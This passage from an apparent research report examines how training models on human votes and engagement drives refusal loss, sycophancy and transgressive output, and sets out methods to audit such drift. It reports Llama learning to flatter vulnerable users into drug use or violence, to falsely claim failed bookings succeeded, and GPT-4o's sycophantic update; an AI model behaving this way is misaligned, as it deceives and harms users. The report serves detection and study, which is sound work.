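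| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% |
| Hate | 41 | 17% | 44% |
| Illicit activity | 443 | 15% | 34% |
| Harassment | 98 | 11% | 45% |
| Violence | 234 | 5% | 57% |
| Sexual | 42 | 5% | 57% |

The last two rows are weak evidence that voters particularly want violent and sexual material, because 5% of 42 is only about two wins. Both rows also have exactly the same percentages, which could be a copying error. Pasch warns against reading much into these categories, since attitudes to such content vary with culture and platform.

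These votes could change a model a lot. A record of 8 wins to 51 losses gives a gap of about 1.85 points in the Bradley-Terry formula (the natural logarithm of 51/8). Suppose a model refuses some kind of request 90% of the time, and a developer trains it on these votes with a KL penalty weight, β, of 0.5. The model would then refuse only 18% of the time, according to the exponential formula for the ideal result of training. For illicit requests, where refusals won 15% and lost 34%, it would still refuse 64% of the time. The actual pressure against refusing is probably stronger than in this estimate, because some of the refusals in Pasch's data were competing with other refusals.

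### What voters wanted instead

None of this shows that people want to be shocked. If one model declines to tell a joke and the other tells it, a voter who picks the joke may just have wanted a joke. To find out whether voters like transgression, researchers would need pairs in which both models answered and one answer was ruder. Pasch compared replies by refusal, length and similarity to the prompt, but not by rudeness. Someone could run a toxicity classifier on the roughly 87,000 ordinary answers in Pasch's data, which would take little compute.

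Training on these votes could still increase transgressive output by making models less likely to refuse. A model that stops refusing will write a racist joke when a user asks for one. The increase should appear on prompts that request offensive material but not on ordinary ones, so a developer who measures drift on only one kind of prompt could find a large change or none.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same preference in a controlled experiment. The researchers gave 480 Americans neutral requests, such as one for classic jokes, along with a motive to adopt. For the joke request, participants imagined either that they were a humorist collecting jokes for a coffee-table book or that they wanted to use the jokes to offend people. They then rated a prepared reply, which was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance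 or full compliance.

Partial compliance meant a reply that sounded cooperative but gave only general information. Zheng and colleagues call it the optimal strategy, but it did best only among the replies that withheld something. It lowered people's positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. People liked full compliance most, whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious.

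The researchers had screened every reply for harmful content, so even the participants who preferred full compliance weren't rewarding anything offensive. The participants were also only pretending, for a few minutes, to want to hurt people, and someone who really wants to might judge the replies differently.

The popularity of partial compliance suggests that training on approval could have another side effect. Zheng and colleagues describe these deliberately vague replies as creating an illusion of compliance. A model rewarded for them would learn to seem more helpful than it is, a mild form of deception that could occur even in polite conversations.

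### Judges that like refusals

AI judges penalize ethical refusals much less than human voters do. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged the same Arena pairs and 27% when Llama 3 70B did, compared with 8% when people voted. After controlling for other features of the replies, both judges penalized technical refusals more than ethical ones, whereas people penalized ethical ones more. The judges' own safety training may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this by comparing judges with and without it.

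A developer who replaces human voters with an AI judge would therefore put less pressure on a model to stop refusing. The choice of reward model also matters. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o on requests that looked harmful. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the user's motive, while the others ranked it lower. Partial compliance often came last, although people preferred it to the other ways of withholding an answer.

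Users can also reward permissive models by switching to them. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect people's choice of model and their willingness to enter risky prompts. Closed models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky prompts. They estimate that forcing every model to follow the same rules could increase closed models' market share. Their results come from votes on a comparison site where users can switch freely, so real customers may be less willing to switch.

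*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,200 replies in which most of the models that refused still gave ethical reasons, which shifted the blame onto the user. Such refusals should have become rare by now if votes alone decided how companies trained their assistants. Companies evidently care about things besides votes, or don't train on votes heavily enough to remove this habit.

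### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example of feedback training gone wrong is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and by 28 April was withdrawing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer explanation. The company normally trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

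An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone changing the main signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering answer scores 0.8 points more on thumbs. With no weight on thumbs, the honest answer leads by 1 point. With equal weights, it leads by 0.1. With 60% of the weight on thumbs, the flattering answer leads by 0.08. A modest change in the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly.

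Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Such tests measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Since thumbs were used in both the training and the test, the test was unlikely to reveal that people were giving a thumbs-up for flattery.

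OpenAI describes a drift toward agreement even in private chats, where nobody else sees a thumbs-up. The thumbs-down button didn't prevent it, presumably because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain at the time.

OpenAI says that the new model flattered users, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Agreeing with an angry user could easily lead the model to insult whoever the user was angry with, but OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened.

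OpenAI also made several changes at once and gives no measurements that would separate their effects. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. Still, OpenAI had better access to the evidence than anyone else, and its explanation doesn't make the company look good.

### Flattery for those who reward it

Williams and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of this problem in a simulation a few months earlier. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that simulated users had marked as especially good or bad. The starting model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly every situation. Within a few rounds it had learned some alarming habits:

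| Simulated conversation | What the model learned to do | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted to hear it | Sycophancy |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Sycophancy, sometimes transgressive |
| Booking a trip | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of it | Falsehood and manipulation |
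| Advice about a risky action | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead | Manipulation |

In another experiment with the therapy-like chats, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

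That pattern fits sycophancy much better than a general tendency toward transgression. A model that had learned that shocking advice was generally popular would have given it to the other 98% of users too. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through the toxicity test that Scott and Roberts used and two sycophancy tests. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users did so, the differences disappeared. A model can encourage someone to take heroin in warm, supportive language, so a low toxicity score is not evidence of good advice.

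The experiment can't show how common such users are, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward validation. They also acknowledge that the setup for risky advice was unrealistic. They didn't test a mix in which some users rewarded insults or crude jokes. Presumably a model could also learn to give those users what they wanted while remaining polite to everyone else.

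### Time spent with Grok

Companies have trained chatbots on people's reactions to make conversations longer since at least 2023, when researchers connected with the chatbot company Chai described such training. Williams and colleagues cite that work as an example of retraining a model on its real users' behaviour. But the length of a conversation is weak evidence of its content. People may keep talking to a chatbot because it is affectionate, crude, argumentative or good at telling stories.

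The most detailed evidence about usage figures and sexual content comes from an early 2026 Washington Post investigation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk returned to xAI's offices in the spring of 2025 and pressed staff to make its chatbot, Grok, more popular. Two people told the reporters that he championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

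Over the same period, xAI loosened its rules on sexual material. It had originally told workers on several teams to skip such material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, according to one employee, the audio team was regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Another employee, who worked with the image generator, said that labeling AI nudes had become acceptable.

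xAI also released companions, which are chatbot characters for users to form a relationship with. The reporters obtained the instructions for one called Ani, an anime-style woman in a lace choker. These told her to be possessive and extremely jealous, to expect the user's complete adoration, and to be "always a little horny". The instructions for other companions told them to leave users wanting more and to revive a flagging conversation with a question or a story.

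Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found similar aims in the app's design. The app sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios. Users could also unlock special clothing for a companion by reaching higher relationship levels or keeping up a "streak".

The companions are the clearest case of someone adding sexual content to keep people engaged. People at xAI wrote this approach into Grok's instructions; Grok did not discover it by optimizing for time spent. Siddiqui and colleagues show that managers wanted more usage and approved sexual features, and that some employees thought they approved the features to increase usage. They don't report that xAI used active seconds as a training reward, or that it had tested whether explicit versions kept people talking longer.

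### Grok's edgy image

Branding is another explanation for many of the same decisions. xAI launched Grok with an edgy and occasionally vulgar personality, well before the push for active seconds. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) says Grok is presented as less restrained than its competitors. Musk has long used sexual jokes in his companies' marketing, including the name "S3XY" for Tesla's range of cars. Ashley St. Clair, who was in a custody dispute with him, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he would show her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for being unafraid to offend.

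Grok's branding could have made it offensive even if xAI had never looked at usage figures. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) reports that Grok went on a Nazi tirade in July 2025. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said the bigger question was whether users had prodded Grok into it or its instructions had been flawed from the start. Neither possibility involves training on crowd approval.

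The two motives are hard to separate, since a company may choose a provocative brand because it expects attention. Internal test results might show whether xAI chose content based on usage figures, keeping explicit features because they raised active seconds and dropping those that didn't. If it would have kept them anyway, the figures made little difference.

### The undressing pictures

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, its social network. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in tiny bikinis, and it published the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Research reported by Fortune (2026) found that sexualized content made up 85% of all the images Grok generated.

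These images were plainly transgressive, and they harmed the people in them. But users had requested them, unlike the nudity that PickScore added, so they show what Grok would do on request and what many people wanted from it. The 85% figure doesn't measure ordinary taste either, because other companies' tools generally refused such requests. That gave people who wanted these images a reason to use Grok, as Kireyev and Vitorino's analysis of risky prompts would predict.

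The controversy coincided with rapid growth. Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December, and it entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced on 6 January that X had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Some people probably downloaded Grok to make such images, but others may have been curious about the news, and Musk was also promoting a new model at the time. The figures therefore don't show how much of the growth came from sexual content.

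Neither xAI nor X responded to questions from Siddiqui and colleagues. Musk said publicly that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and xAI would immediately fix any failure caused by people manipulating prompts.

xAI's restrictions came in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, although Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app remained free for this purpose. Critics accused the company of making money from the abuse. X's safety team then announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to a statement read out on PBS. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app after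 the announcement.

The California attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI began recruiting more safety staff. Its AI safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

### Other companies' decisions

Grok's main competitors have kept stricter limits. Techweez (2026) reports that Google's usage policy bars its Gemini chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anthropic's policy restricts explicit text from its chatbot, Claude, which doesn't generate images directly.

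OpenAI came closer to following xAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely. Its stated reason was that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

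Shopifreaks' *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely after pushback from staff and investors* (2026) lists other reasons. Some staff thought the project conflicted with OpenAI's mission. The company had trained its models to avoid explicit content, which made them hard to retrain, and it had trouble filtering illegal material out of the training data. Investors worried about OpenAI's reputation and saw limited business benefit. TechSpot links the investors' concern to the backlash against Grok and lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides.

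Grok's downloads grew, but the investors' doubts also matter. A feature can increase the time people spend with a chatbot and still be a poor investment if it brings lawsuits or drives away business customers. Training a model only on time spent would leave out those costs.

*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, launched in August, has stricter limits on explicit content and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan argues that this proves OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and leaves the adult version as it is because harm is profitable. The launch shows that OpenAI can impose such limits, but the company may also think adults should have more freedom. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) (Portuguese for "ChatGPT considers allowing an adult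 content option") reported that, as of September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content remained in force.

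## How to detect a drift toward transgressive content

OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the GPT-4o update. A team that trains on votes could similarly miss a drift toward insults or sexual content, because approval may rise along with the drift. The team needs to measure transgressive output separately from approval, from before training until after release. Researchers have developed most of the methods, though often for other faults, such as flattery or jargon.

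### Testing the reward before training

The easiest check requires no training. The team takes ordinary outputs, writes a second version of each that differs only by an added insult, taboo reference or sexual detail, and scores both versions with the reward model. If the versions with insults score higher on average, training will probably make the model ruder.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such counterfactual pairs to test for features such as jargon. A language model rewrites each answer to strengthen one feature while keeping others, such as length, about the same. People also judge 100 examples per feature, which shows whether the reward model favors the feature more than they do. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is stricter, counting a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model's score responds to changes in both directions and its preferences differ from people's choices.

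Even a reward model that agrees with human voters can cause drift. If voters like insults, it will score insults highly, and training on it will produce a ruder model. The team should record the reward gap and the human choices separately, because the gap helps predict drift, while the choices help show whether the cause is the crowd's taste or an error in the reward model.

Rewriting a text to change one feature can accidentally change others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, even though it was told to change only the chosen feature. One test changed whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The researchers added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. A simple comparison would suggest that the vowel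 lowered the score by 2 points.

Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference to the score. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method assumes that accidental changes are the same in both directions. This may not hold for insults, because a language model with safety training might remove an insult cleanly but put back a weaker one or refuse to add one. People should read a sample of the pairs and discard any where something else has changed.

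A regression on existing outputs is a useful second check because it needs no rewriting. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in a large set of chatbot conversations, including sexually explicit content, and then estimated how much each feature added to the reward. A version for this audit could be:

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + b_1\,\text{insult}_{ij} + b_2\,\text{taboo}_{ij} + b_3\,\text{sexual}_{ij} + c_1\,\text{length}_{ij} + c_2\,\text{quality}_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

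Here $r_{ij}$ is the reward for output $j$ to prompt $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the reward that the features don't explain. The term $\alpha_i$ gives each prompt its own baseline, so the regression compares only answers to the same prompt. If $b_1$ is 0.5, an insult adds half a point to the reward when length, quality and the other features are held equal.

Revel and colleagues ran their regression on the reward model before and after it was trained on human preferences. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the trained model penalized sexually explicit content. A team that trains on upvotes could use the same comparison to see how the votes changed its reward model.

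The regression can't separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. Holding quality fixed can also mislead, because an insult may lower the quality rating. The team should run the regression with and without quality and report both results.

The same methods work for pictures. Mannering and colleagues scored 16,000 edited faces, and Abdel Magid and colleagues ran regressions on matched pictures of people who differed in race and gender. Scoring pictures that differ only in clothing would test for sexualization.

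### From a reward gap to a forecast

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a reward gap turns into drift. They were studying sycophancy, but the result holds for any feature that an output either has or lacks. In the notation used earlier, where a smaller β means stronger training, the ideal result of training changes the feature's share by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\operatorname{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

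Here $g$ is 1 for a transgressive output and 0 for any other. The covariance and the average in the denominator are both over the starting model's outputs. The share rises if transgressive outputs have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than the rest.

A team can therefore use outputs it already has to forecast the drift. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are edgy, and that $e^{r/\beta}$ averages 3 for the edgy ones and 1 for the others. Training should raise the edgy share from 1% to 30/(30 + 990), or about 2.9%. This forecast is rough because it depends on only ten edgy outputs.

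Because examples were scarce, Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to produce them. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, consistent with the difference in average reward.

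A team could do the same with 64 crude and 64 polite answers per prompt. But answers a model writes on instruction may be cruder than those it produces by itself, or crude in a different way. An average gap also predicts the effect of light training better than the effect of heavy training, because a few very high-scoring outputs can reverse the effect when training is heavy.

### Measuring drift as optimization gets stronger

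During training, the team gives the same harmless prompts to the starting model and to versions optimized more and more strongly for crowd approval. Prompts that request offensive material belong in a separate set, so that the team doesn't mistake a drop in refusals for drift.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a standard plot for studying over-optimization. The horizontal axis is the KL divergence from the starting model, and the vertical axis shows scores from the reward model used in training and from a second one not used in training. The team can add a curve for the transgressive share. The plot also suits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model because, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods degrade similarly at larger KL divergences.

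A rising curve isn't enough to blame the votes, because training on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The audit therefore needs a control run with an unrelated reward. One option is a reward model trained on the same outputs with the votes randomly shuffled. The control should move as far from the starting model as the main run does. In an invented example:

| KL divergence from the starting model | Trained on real votes | Trained on shuffled votes |
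|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.4% |

At the largest distance, the transgressive share rose by 3.9 percentage points with real votes and by 0.4 with shuffled votes, so the votes account for about 3.5 points of the increase.

Scott and Roberts used a single KL weight for all their models, so their experiment can't show whether toxicity would have kept changing with stronger training. The direction of their results also depended on the training prompts, so it is worth repeating the whole curve with more than one set of prompts.

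Best-of-n selection produces a drift curve with less compute. The team generates 64 outputs per prompt once, then draws random batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from them and finds the winner of each batch.

### How many outputs the team needs

Small increases in a rare fault take a lot of data to detect. The usual formula for the number of outputs from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

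where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the transgressive shares before and after training. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, the term in square brackets is 0.0247 and the denominator is 0.000025, so the team needs about 7,700 outputs from each model.

| Rise to detect | Outputs needed from each model |
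|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |

El and Zou's experiment appears to have tested 1,024 outputs per model. At that sample size, a fault found in 1% of outputs would have to rise to about 2.7% before a study had an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The formula treats every output as independent, but ten answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 7,700 prompts with one answer each are more informative than 770 prompts with ten answers each.

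It also assumes perfect labels, which matters even more. In a test described below, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 65% of toxic comments and 18.8% of non-toxic ones. With those error rates, a real rise from 1.0% to 1.5% would increase the flagged share from about 19.3% to 19.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 460,000 outputs from each model.

### Checking after release

After release, the team can compare the top-rated outputs with a random sample of all outputs. If 6% of the top-rated outputs are transgressive but only 1% of the sample is, further training on the ratings will probably increase the share of transgressive outputs. Some outputs may rank at the top only because they happened to get generous raters. To correct for this, the team can choose the top outputs using half of the raters and check their scores with the other half.

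An average rating can hide a divisive output, as in this invented example on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Regular readers | People from the group the joke is about | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild joke | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Ethnic joke | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

If the team doesn't know which group each rater belongs to, it can look for outputs with many top and bottom ratings and few in between. Neither method counts people who stopped using the product because it offended them, so the team should also ask some former users why they left.

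### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Most of this audit depends on automatic labels. Google's Perspective, the tool behind much of the research on toxicity, stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year. Language models will probably replace it. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared several tools on posts about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women:

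| Tool | Share of its flags that were correct | Share of toxic posts it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 37% | 58% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% |

OpenAI's tool missed seven out of eight toxic posts, yet its overall accuracy was 89%, because most posts weren't toxic. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool finds rare faults.

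A classifier's errors can also cancel out in one community and inflate the measured toxicity rate in another. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) checked a detector on 766 posts from online communities that discuss AI. In the polarized communities, it missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 others, so its toxicity rate was nearly right. In general AI communities, it flagged 3.1% of posts, while people marked only 1.8% as toxic. The main difficulty was telling strong criticism from toxicity.

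The most worrying errors in detecting drift are those that grow as the model's style changes. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found such an error using 1.25 million news comments labelled by people. Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they".

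Suppose that training on likes teaches a model to address readers directly, but not to insult them. If the share of its comments with four or more words addressing the reader rises from 10% to 30%, and the rest have none, the share that Haiku flags will rise from about 16% to 24%. A team that relied on Haiku would wrongly report a drift toward transgressive content. Yue found the same bias on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations with chatbots, so it is a bigger problem for audits of social media posts than for audits of assistants.

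Quotation, irony and friendly swearing cause a similar problem, because the words look offensive even when the message isn't. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) divides harmless comments into those with and without offensive terms, and counts how many of each GPT-4o wrongly flags. A team can build its own test set the same way, adding quoted insults, sarcastic remarks and ordinary sentences in several dialects.

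Classifiers are also poor at measuring severity. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify, a popular classifier, gives a wide range of toxic texts nearly the same score, close to its maximum of 1. An average score could therefore stay level while threats replaced ordinary swearing. Human raters should grade the flagged outputs for severity, and the team should report the worst grades separately.

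Even if a large sample of $n$ outputs contains no severe cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$. For 7,700 outputs, that is about 1 in 2,600, or nearly 400 severe cases a day for a service that writes a million replies daily.

### Judges with tastes of their own

A language model prompted with a written question is more flexible than a fixed classifier, but its answers depend on which model the team picks. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges. Llama classed 81% of requests about regulated advice and automated decisions as safe, while Gemma classed only 13% as safe, mostly because it used the label "dual use" more often. The judges agreed more about violence and other overt harms, which is more encouraging for finding threats than for finding taboo jokes.

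Judges' verdicts also changed when the researchers paraphrased or translated the same answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier research in which apologetic or wordy phrasing affected safety judgements and toxicity labels varied with dialect. Training can easily change how wordy a model is, so a judge's safety verdicts might change when only the model's style has changed.

High agreement can be misleading here too. One judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across six languages 98.7% of the time on the advice questions. Corrected for chance, its agreement was just 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, because it gave almost every answer the same verdict.

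No single probe covers every fault. El and Zou's five probes, for example, didn't test for slurs or sexual content. The team needs separate probes for insults, hostility to opposing groups, sexual content and taboo jokes. It should also test separately for falsehood, flattery and compliance.

### Using people to correct the labels

When there are too many outputs to read, raters can correct a classifier's estimate by checking a well-chosen sample. Suppose a classifier flags 400 of 8,000 outputs. Raters read all 400 and confirm that 60 are transgressive. They also read a random 1,000 of the 7,600 unflagged outputs and find 2 transgressive ones, which implies about 15 in that group. The estimated total is 75, or 0.94% of all outputs, compared with the 5% that the classifier flagged.

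The uncertainty comes mostly from the unflagged outputs. Finding 2 in 1,000 is consistent with anything from about 2 to 55 in the whole group, so the true share could be as high as 1.4%. A more accurate classifier reduces this uncertainty. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a second program to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong for people to review. Among the remaining labels, reviewers found only 4 toxic conversations in 4,800 labelled non-toxic, and 7 non-toxic ones in 200 labelled toxic.

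The team has to repeat this check for every version of the model, because measuring the classifier's error rates once and adjusting all later results can fail, as Yue shows. Toxicity fell slightly in deeper replies according to human labels, but rose by 0.93 percentage points per level according to Haiku's. The standard adjustment more than doubled this false rise, to 2.02 points, because it assumes that errors are equally common everywhere. A thousand human labels, spread across the comments that mattered most to the trend, were enough to rule out the rise.

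Raters should see the prompt along with the output, but not which version of the model wrote it. Two sets of raters judged some of the replies in Yue's data. Raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% of these replies toxic, while raters who also saw the comment it answered called 1.2% toxic.

Raters should also come from several groups, including people the jokes are likely to target. Their disagreements often reflect real differences in values or training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same guidelines. Agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical approaches.

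An AI judge can learn from such disagreements. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), five people rated 36 items on scales such as perceived harm. The researchers gave the judge examples with each person's rating and reasons, instead of a single agreed label. But they tested the judge against the average of the five ratings, which would hide the outputs that some people love and others hate. A team looking for divisive content should test the judge against each group separately, and report both the share of outputs that every group finds offensive and the share that at least one group does.

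## How to counter the drift, and what it costs

A team that finds a drift can change which reactions it counts, give some people's approval more weight than others', or limit the training. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from social media, where platforms have adjusted their ranking formulas for years.

### Counting different reactions

Facebook's angry face is the best-documented case. In 2017 Facebook began counting every emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) as five likes when it ranked posts, according to internal documents described in the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and showed a stronger emotion. According to an internal note reported by KVIA, Facebook set its weights for early 2018 by running experiments in which some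 posts got a few extra likes or comments, then using the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting rather than what they approved of.

An angry face can mean that the reader shares the author's anger or is angry with the author. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click it to show dislike, although this would have made Facebook show more posts of the same kind. Facebook lowered its value in steps. This table applies them to two invented posts:

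| Period | Value of an angry face, in likes | Post with 250 likes | Post with 100 likes and 60 angry faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 250 | 400 |
| 2018 | 4 | 250 | 340 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 250 | 190 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 250 | 100 |

After the last change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity was unaffected. Unlike misinformation, the last two are close to shock, so this is some evidence that changing how reactions are counted can reduce transgressive content. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the size of the effects. At about the same time, Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each, so the change to the angry face may not explain the whole effect.

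Reason (2021) objected that the coverage made too much of anger. "Love" had also been worth five likes, and people clicked it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million clicks on the angry face. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook mainly rewarded anger. But a post's rank depends on its own reactions, and Facebook's researchers found angry faces "much more frequent" on toxic political posts and misinformation, so a small number of clicks could raise those posts' rank a lot. The low overall number of angry faces also helps explain why dropping them had no visible downside. Even at five points each, they would have supplied under 2% of the points from likes, loves and angry faces combined.

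Facebook's heavy weighting of reshared material also made angry voices louder, according to company memos quoted by The Wall Street Journal (2021), and toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". On X, however, reposts matched people's values better than any other reaction. Both findings can be true because people share attacks they agree with. A developer who stops counting replies but still rewards shares may therefore keep much of the hostility.

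In August 2026, 404 Media quoted an X post by Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. He wrote that X had recently given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data and did not define ragebait. If he is right, part of the drop may reflect fewer posts from strangers of any kind.

The earlier example of the mild and provocative posts shows how the boost could work. The mild post had 8 points from likes and 2.7 from replies, and the provocative one had 4 and 10.8. If the boost multiplies reply points by 15 for friends' posts, a friend's mild post scores 48.5 and outranks a stranger's provocative one at 14.8. But a friend's provocative post scores 166. The boost therefore helps keep strangers' provocations below friends' posts, but it still rewards friends for being provocative. A chatbot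 has no equivalent of a friend's post, though its developer could count a follow-up question as a good sign and a complaint as a bad one.

### Demoting borderline posts

Zuckerberg's 2018 note proposed instead that the company show people fewer posts that come close to breaking its rules. If posts get more engagement as they approach the limit, a penalty that also increases can cancel that advantage. This should work wherever the company draws the line, as long as software can recognize borderline posts.

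Facebook's demotions often failed because some posts' ranking scores were too high for the penalty to matter. When its software classified a post as bad, it could cut the post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving usually pushed a post far down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with that score could still rank first after its score was halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The demotions failed on the most popular bad posts, which did the most harm.

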